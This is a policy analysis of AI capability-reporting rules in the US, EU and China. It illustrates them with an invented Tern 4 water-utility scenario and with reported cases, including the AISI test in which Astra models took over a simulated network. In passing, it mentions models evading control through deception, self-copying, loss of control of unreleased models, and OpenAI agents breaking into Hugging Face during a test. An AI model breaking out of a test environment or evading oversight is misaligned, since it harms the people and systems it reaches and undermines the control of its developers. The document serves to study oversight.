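The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses. Until Commerce wrote a more precise test, though, companies used a training compute threshold of 10²⁶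 operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Companies had to report:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out a model's dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

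The government's standards institute, NIST, was due to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence events, or copy itself. The order didn't require them to run those tests, so a company that hadn't run any had no results to report.

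This duty would have provided more of the information needed for a capability warning than the state laws do. Oakmere would have had to give the government Tern 4's actual test results, even if nobody had been hurt and whether or not it planned to release the model. The results would have shown the capability and the affected domain. Companies also had to describe their safeguards and the security of the weights, which would have covered part of the mitigation status, but they did not have to report how many people could use the model.

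The confidence field would have contained much less information. The order did not explicitly require a company to report the number of runs, how many other tasks it had tried, or how the test differed from real conditions. An official might have read that Tern 4 took over a water utility's network without learning that it had failed to take over two others.

The order also required reports "on an ongoing basis" without fixing a schedule. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using its powers to compel developers to report. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any large training run it had carried out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, including ones on red-team results, and the company would have 30 days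 to answer. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most about 15 companies.

Under that timetable, Oakmere's notice for the first quarter of 2028 would have been due on 15 April. If the bureau had sent its questions the same day, it might not have received the result of the 2 March test until 15 May, 74 days after the finding. That would have been 17 days before the planned public release, too late to complete the 30 days of work on pump controls that the invented warning requested.

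The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and three days later he signed a second order requiring agencies to review what they had done under it. A president can revoke any duty that rests on an executive order this quickly. A future president could also restore this one by executive order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, which it has to do every few years.

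Sending the results abroad would also have been difficult. If a company asked for confidential treatment, the Act allowed disclosure only when the president determined that withholding the information would harm national defence.

### What developers have to tell Washington now

The Trump administration became more concerned about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, a restricted release. The White House considered a government review before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Five large developers also have testing agreements with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

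In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor hired under that deadline may well see a dangerous test result, but the instruction to hire auditors does not itself require anyone to report the result to the government.

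Voluntary disclosure sometimes works. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers found something dangerous and told officials, who told the people who could fix it, which is close to the sequence a capability warning needs. But the companies chose what to disclose and when. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that developers hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

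Once officials know about a capability, they can act on it with powers they already have. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, according to CSIS. Hashim and colleagues say a proposed requirement for approval before release would formalise what the administration already does. A company that expects officials to object to a launch has a strong reason to show them its tests, but much less reason to do so for a model it doesn't plan to release.

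### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

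The bill borrows California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of injury or death for two of them, stolen weights and loss of control. The clause on deceptive models also applies before any harm occurs, as it does in the states, so only the fourth kind would require harm. As in New York and Illinois, developers would normally have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if people were in imminent danger.

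These changes would cover some of the most useful early evidence. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test would probably count as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term. Tern 4's success in the laboratory wouldn't count as an incident, just as it doesn't under the state laws.

The bill also defines catastrophic risk more broadly. It adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model might help someone make or release, so it could cover the human-directed cyberattacks that the state definitions leave out.

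The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send a summary of catastrophic risks from *internal use* every three months, or on another schedule agreed with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a broader duty to report catastrophic risk from a developer's models in general. The bill's text requires the Under Secretary to set up a way to submit such reports, but the only regular report it plainly requires is the one on internal use. If Congress means the broader duty, it should put it in the text, because the narrower one would leave the same gap as the summary California requires.

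The federal release report would be better than California's in two ways. Developers would have to publish the results of their risk assessments, while California accepts summaries. They would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they published with redactions, which in California stays in the developer's own files. But the federal report would be due at the same time as California's, on or before deployment.

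The Under Secretary could also issue regulations requiring more information in incident reports, such as a model's name, the number of test runs or the state of its safeguards. The bill itself requires about as little as the state laws do. These additions would improve incident reports but would not require developers to report laboratory findings.

Such findings might reach the government faster through independent verifiers. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would monitor the company continuously, including models used only inside it, and would have access to staff and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would send the same report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and certify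 that it left out nothing material.

A verifier who saw the Tern 4 result in March could therefore report it to the federal government before release without Oakmere's permission, though how soon is less certain. If the verifier had submitted its last report on 1 February, the next might not be due until 1 August. The bill also provides for supplemental reports and defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is present or impending, which could give a verifier grounds to report sooner. Because the verifier's main task is to judge whether the company manages its risks adequately, the report might give less space to a well-managed danger than to a badly managed one.

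### Approval, embedded testers and smaller bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

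Under such a system, review would usually begin when a developer applied to release a model. Officials could refuse to decide until they had seen the tests, which would give them a strong way to get information before customers had the model. Applications would not cover findings in models that nobody plans to release, so officials would have to rely on monitoring inside the company to learn of them.

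The SAFE AI Act addresses that problem more directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external deployment. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft.

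Under that arrangement, a government employee would often make the capability finding, so the developer wouldn't need to report it. The official writing a warning could ask that colleague how many runs the model had made and what the test left out. The arrangement could miss results that the company's own researchers got during training, before the evaluators had started work. Another problem is that most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

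Government testers would need enough staff and equipment to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, about a similar plan, that a requirement to test every model before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them. It also suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That argument is persuasive for warnings, since a private verifier has to report a finding before an official can use it.

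Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, released on 7 October, is a set of proposals and not yet a bill. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), it calls for federal safety standards, audits before release, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and "reporting of serious failures". That phrase fits incidents better than test findings, so under her plan the US government would more likely learn about Tern 4's test through the audit or its own experts. Cantwell also wants a secure channel to Beijing for malfunctions, losses of control and other serious incidents, but a successful test doesn't clearly fit that list either.

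Two narrower bills focus on information. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report "dangerous activity" to the Commerce Secretary. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, they would have to report within seven days of discovering the activity, and Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases within 48 hours. Commerce would choose the models and set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

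Whether a test result alone would require a report under Moran's bill could thus depend on how Commerce wrote the thresholds. Officials could change the thresholds as models improve, but writing them could take years. In 2022, Congress told the government's cybersecurity agency to define which cyber incidents operators of critical infrastructure must report, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule.

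The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models on their own, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Because the Act covers a capability, this tracking could happen before any harm occurred. It would show the government trends in one kind of ability, which would help more with deciding what to test next than with describing what a particular model had just done to a water utility.

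### China's duties and guidance

China has no general AI law. Its reporting rules come from separate measures on cybersecurity and online services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued several of these measures.

| Document | Legal force | What leads to a report or filing | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | An incident of the second-lowest grade or above | Harm |
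| Rules on flaws in network products (2021) | Binding | A supplier finds a flaw in its own product | Weaknesses, before harm |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Launch of certain public services; illegal content or use | Content and users' conduct |
| AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding, but no specific duty for developers | Nothing | State support and supervision |
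| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 and 2025) | Guidance | Nothing | Many risks, including dangerous capabilities |

### Damage reports within hours

The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures* took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators", a term that covers almost any company that runs an online service in China. An incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data in it, and has bad effects on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a defect, human error or a natural disaster. The Measures sort incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major.

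Operators must report any incident graded "relatively major" or above. The grade depends on measures such as how long a service is down and how many people lose water or power. An incident is "relatively major" if it causes a direct loss of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leaks a million people's personal data, and "particularly major" if either figure reaches 100 million. The 5 million yuan threshold is less than a thousandth of California's $1 billion threshold.

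The deadlines are also far shorter than any in the American laws. An operator of critical infrastructure must report to the authority that supervises its sector and to the police within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours, and other operators have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. For the two highest grades of incident, the authorities must then pass the report to the national level within an hour, or half an hour if it involves critical infrastructure.

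The report must cover the system affected, the time, place, type and grade of the incident, the damage, and the response so far. It must also give the probable cause, how the situation may develop, any evidence about the attacker and the flaw used, and what help the operator needs. An operator that can't yet establish the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest later. The operator must submit a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident. This is a sensible design for urgent messages, and it closely resembles the two steps of the 1986 nuclear convention. An AI reporting rule could copy most of it.

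Suppose a company in Hangzhou had built Tern 4 and tested it on a replica of a water utility. The measures wouldn't require a report, because the test wouldn't have harmed a real network. If the model escaped and shut down a real utility, Beijing could hear about it the same morning. But the first report would come from the utility, whose engineers might notice only that the intruder was unusually fast. The developer might be the only one who knew an AI model was responsible, and its own systems might be undamaged.

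A Chinese rule on software flaws requires a report when a flaw is found, even if it has caused no harm. Since September 2021, a supplier that discovers a security flaw in one of its own network products has had two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report gives the product's name and version, the flaw's technical features, and how much damage it could do. These entries resemble the capability field of a warning, but they describe the flawed product rather than the model that found the flaw. If Tern 4 discovered a flaw in another company's pump controller, the controller's maker would have to report the flaw once it knew, but would not have to mention Tern 4.

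### Filing and testing before a public launch

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public there. They therefore do not cover a model that only a company's own engineers use, and EU rules largely do not either.

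If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, a company applying to launch a chatbot sends the CAC's local office a report on its own assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. Chinese officials therefore have a file on the model before the public can use it, which American federal officials have no legal right to demand.

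The file is mostly about content. A technical document from 2024, succeeded by a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks for companies to check. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of business and personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Testers pick at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate sample of questions that it should not answer.

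Such a test measures whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, not what the chatbot is capable of. Two chatbots could both give acceptable answers to 950 of the 1,000 questions even if only one of them could hack into a power station. A refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that question.

The same document also touches on the subject of a capability warning. It advises companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and for misuse in writing malicious software or making biological and chemical weapons. But it provides no pass mark or set of questions for these risks, so a company could take the advice seriously and still have nothing about these abilities in its file.

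After launch, a provider must report to the authorities any illegal content it finds and any users who do illegal things with the service. These reports could reveal a dangerous capability. If a user got a chatbot to write working code for an attack on a power station, the provider would have to report the misuse even if the attack never took place. The report would probably focus on the user, and the provider wouldn't have to find out how often the model could write such code.

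Chinese officials can also demand more. Under the measures, they may inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 also reaches companies outside the measures, because it obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Beijing can therefore probably obtain almost any test result it knows about, with fewer legal obstacles than Washington. It must first learn that the result exists, however, and the filing rules do not require a company to mention a test of an unreleased model's hacking skill.

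### Capability in Chinese law and guidance

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version with an article on AI. Under that article, the state is to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This gives regulators a basis in national law for future rules on dangerous models. The article doesn't specify what developers must monitor or report, so it doesn't by itself require them to send test results to the CAC.

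The *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers dangerous capabilities much more fully. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and a second version a year later. It discusses the use of AI in cyberattacks and in making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. The second version also suggests grading risk by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely. The framework recommends sharing information about AI threats, but it is guidance, so it doesn't legally require a company to report an alarming result.

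Chinese authorities thus have a fast, detailed system for reporting harm, a filing system focused on content, and a non-binding document that describes dangerous capabilities. Connecting the three would require few new rules or procedures. The CAC could add tests of models' hacking and biological skills to the assessment that companies already file, and a rule like the one on software flaws could require companies to report a serious result within two days.

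New legislation may give China an opportunity to require developers to report test results. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Because the life cycle begins with development, these standards could cover tests on models that the public has never used. The announcement did not commit the government to requiring developers to report the results.

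## How much of a warning these reports can fill in

To fill in a field of a capability warning, a law must require the developer to hand over the relevant information. The developer must do so before any harm occurs and early enough for the state receiving the warning to act, and the information must go to a body that is allowed to share it. A law that doesn't meet these conditions can leave the official writing the warning with nothing to send, even if it covers every subject the warning should include.

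A reasonable minimum for "soon enough" is 30 days before customers can use the model, because the invented warning about Tern 4 gave water companies 30 days to separate their pump controls from their office networks. This is lenient, since operators can stop some industrial equipment only once a year.

### Field by field

The table covers a case in which a developer's laboratory has found a dangerous capability in a model the developer plans to release, and nobody has been hurt. "Supplied" means that the law meets all four conditions. "Partly supplied" means that the developer must provide some information on the subject before any harm, but too late, in too little detail, only on request, or to an office that can't freely share it. New York and Illinois share a column with California because the three states' reports have nearly the same contents. The table treats the New York and Illinois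 laws as if they were already in force.

| Field | California, New York, Illinois | EU, Code signatory | EU, other provider | US federal law | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and developer | Partly supplied: on release | Supplied: early notice | Supplied: early notice | Absent | Partly supplied: filing before public launch |
| Capability | Partly supplied: a summary, on release | Partly supplied: full results, on release | Partly supplied: results, on request | Absent | Absent |
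| Confidence | Absent | Partly supplied: methods and scores, on release | Partly supplied: on request | Absent | Absent |
| Affected domain | Partly supplied: broad category, on release | Partly supplied: on release | Partly supplied: on request | Absent | Absent |
| Mitigation status | Partly supplied: general account, on release | Partly supplied: detailed account, on release | Partly supplied: on request | Absent | Partly supplied: refusal tests, mostly on content |

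Only the model's name and developer get full marks, because the Article 52 notice gives both and can reach the European Commission months before release. Even that is generous, since the notice may arrive before training ends, in which case it can't identify the version that testers later used. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for these details than for the others, because a first message can use a reference code for an unannounced model.

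A provider that has signed the Code gives the AI Office nearly everything an official would want under the other four headings. Those cells are marked "partly supplied" because the Model Report is due only on release and the AI Office must then work within the Act's confidentiality rules. Anyone who thinks a warning on release day is still worth sending could reasonably rate the EU higher here. A provider that hasn't signed must keep evaluation results in its technical documentation, but the AI Office has to know enough to ask for them.

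The "absent" entry for confidence in the state column is open to dispute, because a large developer's release report has to describe the role of outside evaluators, which a recipient would want to know. But the developer can name its evaluators without giving the number of runs, the failures or the ways in which the test differed from real conditions, and a recipient couldn't judge the finding from a name. The states do better on sharing, because developers publish these reports and any foreign government can read them without asking permission.

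China's mark for mitigation status is the weakest "partly supplied" in the table. A company's filing does describe a safeguard, because it shows how often its chatbot refused a set of forbidden questions, but hardly any of those questions concern hacking or weapons. The federal column is empty. The US government probably knows more about American models than any other government does, but it learns about them through voluntary reports and testing, which a developer can stop.

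Nearly all of these marks depend on a planned release. If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, most of them become "absent".

### What training compute can tell a recipient

An Article 52 notice usually contains one number, the model's training compute. A recipient could use it to estimate how large and expensive the model was, and so how many other companies could afford to build one like it. That estimate would help fill in the entry on who else may soon have the capability. The recipient couldn't use the number to fill in the capability entry, because training compute doesn't show which tasks the model can perform.

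*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute thresholds only as an initial filter, to pick out models that might be risky. Developers of those models would then have to notify the authorities and face closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, and the results would help to decide which safeguards are appropriate. A warning to another state needs those results, which a compute figure alone does not provide.

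The compute threshold is also missing more models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026).

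SB 53 and the two similar state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Claude model below that threshold would need no release report in California, and an incident involving it wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. For such a model, every "partly supplied" entry in the state column becomes "absent". The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of the models that fall below the state threshold.

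Kaplan's statement is about most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws may well cover those two. But the gap should grow as developers learn to use compute more efficiently. Suppose, as an illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027, which is no longer above the American threshold, and about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2030, which is below the European one. The ability would be just as dangerous, and many more companies could afford it.

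Changes in training methods also make the number harder to interpret. According to the research group Epoch AI, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 per cent of the compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, and using more compute reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely on later training in reasoning, on artificial training data, and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Epoch AI observes that regulations often leave this work out of the count.

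Kaplan describes a similar problem with pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a network.

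### Rules about uses and rules about capabilities

Most governments that might receive a warning have no leading AI developer at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. It is based on a provision-by-provision reading of the original texts in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, setting prohibitions and checking for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. It also records where a jurisdiction had no rule.

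Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They conclude that enforcement therefore comes only after harm has occurred. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The four-to-one ratio counts prohibitions, so it doesn't directly measure how many laws require developers to report capabilities. It is still a bad sign for a warning system, because a government that regulates only uses has little reason to collect test results. Such a government would also have trouble acting on a warning from another state. If the law prohibits using AI to attack a water utility, a regulator has nothing to enforce when it hears that a model has become able to do so. Its ordinary powers over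 water companies may be enough to get pump controls off the office network, but probably not to restrict access to the model. Most governments in the sample also couldn't pass the problem to their AI testers, because almost none of the evaluation bodies have power to act on what they find.

### The Astra result of 1 December

In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made a capability finding much like the one about Tern 4. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

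Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had planted no route for them to find. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that limit what the result means. A British official could have used these published facts to write the following warning:

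> **1. Reference.** This is the first message on these models. Its status is confirmed.  
> **2. Capability.** With their cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (a pre-release version) and GPT-6 Astra took administrative control of the research section of a simulated company network. The network followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. We gave the models an objective and no further help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and we attach its definition.  
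> **3. Confidence.** GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. All runs used one network. It had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attacks. One standard protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error gave the models better starting access than we intended. Because of these conditions, the result probably overstates the danger to a well-defended company. However, an attacker with better tools, more money or human guidance could be more successful than our test suggests. We have high confidence in the test result and low to moderate confidence that the models could do this to a well-defended company.  
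> **4. Affected domain.** The risk is a cyberattack on company networks, especially those run on company premises. The test did not cover cloud-based networks or industrial equipment.  
> **5. Mitigation status, 1 December.** Both models are available to customers with safeguards on. We did not test how well those safeguards work.  
> **6. Others.** We have not yet run this test on other developers' models.  
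> **7. Request.** We request that you ask organisations to reassess now how well they could withstand such an attack.  
> **8. Contact and update.** We attach details of a technical contact. We will write again when we have tested other models.

The run counts are good evidence about this network. Twelve successes in twelve runs support a true success rate of at least about 78 per cent, and eleven in eleven support at least 76 per cent. The eleven-run count leaves out runs that didn't finish. If there was one unfinished run and it is counted as a failure, the lower bound drops from 76 to about 66 per cent.

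Because of the setup error, all 23 successes came from a network that was easier to attack than the one AISI had designed. A few runs with the error fixed would be more informative than another hundred with it in place. The lack of defenders probably matters even more. A company with security staff on a night shift would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack, although the fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Constantin.

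Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra separately, published results that would improve the confidence field because they include failures. A recipient who saw only AISI's perfect score might think that the model never fails. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges in tests against real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group.

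The most serious gap is in the mitigation field. AISI switched off the safeguards for its tests, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. If criminals in a foreign country can buy access to the model, one of the first things that country's government should ask is what the model can do with safeguards on. OpenAI is best placed to answer.

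### What the laws would have made OpenAI report

AISI could write its own warning because it had made the finding. If it had not tested the models, officials would have depended on what the law required OpenAI to report. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a few days after AISI tested the pre-release version on 10–13 November. The table assumes that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that OpenAI released it in the EU at the same time as elsewhere.

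| Law | What OpenAI owed for GPT-6.2 Astra | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| California, release report | A summary of its risk assessments and their results, and of outside evaluators' role | Mid-November, at launch |
| California, summary on internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally | 31 December, on a calendar-quarter schedule |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing, because the laws take effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
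| EU, Article 52 notice | Evidence that the model met the condition, usually its training compute | Two weeks after OpenAI knew that the model would meet the condition |
| EU, Code of Practice | The full Model Report | Mid-November, or about 9 December with the 15-day extension |
| US federal law | Nothing | None |
| China | Nothing, since OpenAI doesn't offer the model to the public in mainland China | None |

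No incident report was due anywhere, because the models attacked a simulated network, hurt nobody and, as far as AISI's accounts show, deceived nobody at OpenAI. The shorter deadlines in New York's and Illinois's laws wouldn't have helped even if those laws had been in force, because they too apply only to incidents.

In its California release report, OpenAI could have met most of the requirement by writing that it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating it also announced publicly at launch. Under OpenAI's definition, a "Critical" model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring safeguards for such a model even during development. But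 a recipient couldn't tell from the label whether the model succeeded once or twelve times, or whether an attack costs $168 or $168,000.

The EU's Model Report would have been much more useful. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had to give the AI Office its test results, its methods and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, which could have supplied what AISI's warning was missing. But if OpenAI took the full extension, the AI Office would have received those results about a week after AISI published its own.

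OpenAI made voluntary statements about GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two, well before most legal deadlines. While Astra was still an "upcoming model", OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching the "Critical" level. By 2 September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). On a calendar-quarter schedule, California's next internal-use summary would have followed four weeks later.

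### The cryptographic weaknesses

The other case is harder because the models were unreleased and the companies have disclosed far less. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that each discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used online while testing these models. They date the discoveries only to "recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and the companies do not regard them as an immediate threat to the public. They also say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

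No reporting law plainly required the companies to do this. California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes a mathematical discovery that hurt nobody and involved no deceptive model. The closest duty is to submit the summary on internal use. If either company had assessed the discovery as a catastrophic risk from its own use of the model, it would have had to mention that assessment in the summary, which would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, perhaps three months later.

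The EU rules don't help much either. Neither company had put the models on the European market, so no Model Report was due. When one of the models goes on sale there, the Code will require a report on its cyber capabilities, but US national security law could prevent the developer from including this finding. China's two-day rule on software flaws applies to a supplier that finds a flaw in its own product, so it wouldn't cover an American laboratory that finds a weakness in mathematics everyone uses. The US government has had no reporting rule of its own since January 2025. The companies may have promised to share such findings in their testing agreements with the government, but any such promise would have been voluntary.

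What other governments learned, and when, is only partly public:

| Date in 2026 | What became known |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government. They have not published the dates. |
| By 3 December | The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that discoveries by American companies affected some cryptography in current use. |
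| 3 December | The NCSC confirmed publicly that the discovery was new and valid. It did not name the algorithms. |
| 5 December | The two companies confirmed that the findings were theirs, and that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. |

A close ally therefore got a private message, while most other governments probably learned from the public announcement. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It isn't public whether the British government knew more than it would discuss. The Prime Minister's office agreed with the American assessment on the same day and added that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). None of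 these accounts mentions a message to Beijing. The US–China channel is for incidents, so a discovery like this one might not qualify.

As a warning, the American announcement was strongest on what recipients should do. Its request was to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. An IT department can start on that without knowing which algorithm is weak. But a large company may have thousands of systems to convert, and it can't tell which to convert first without the algorithm's name or any idea of what resources an attack would require.

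The American messages seemed to contradict each other on confidence, which was worse than leaving that field empty. The three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Separate grades for how solid the finding was and how soon anyone could use it would have made that clear.

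The message also didn't identify the finding it was about. Because the NSA gave no details, readers couldn't tell whether it was warning about unrelated research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, on cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Martin reported that Whitehouse had to explain on 3 December that the two were "not in the same ballpark". By then, markets had reacted to what *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) called a week of conflicting warnings. One line identifying the finding and ruling out the other research would have prevented much of the confusion without helping an attacker.

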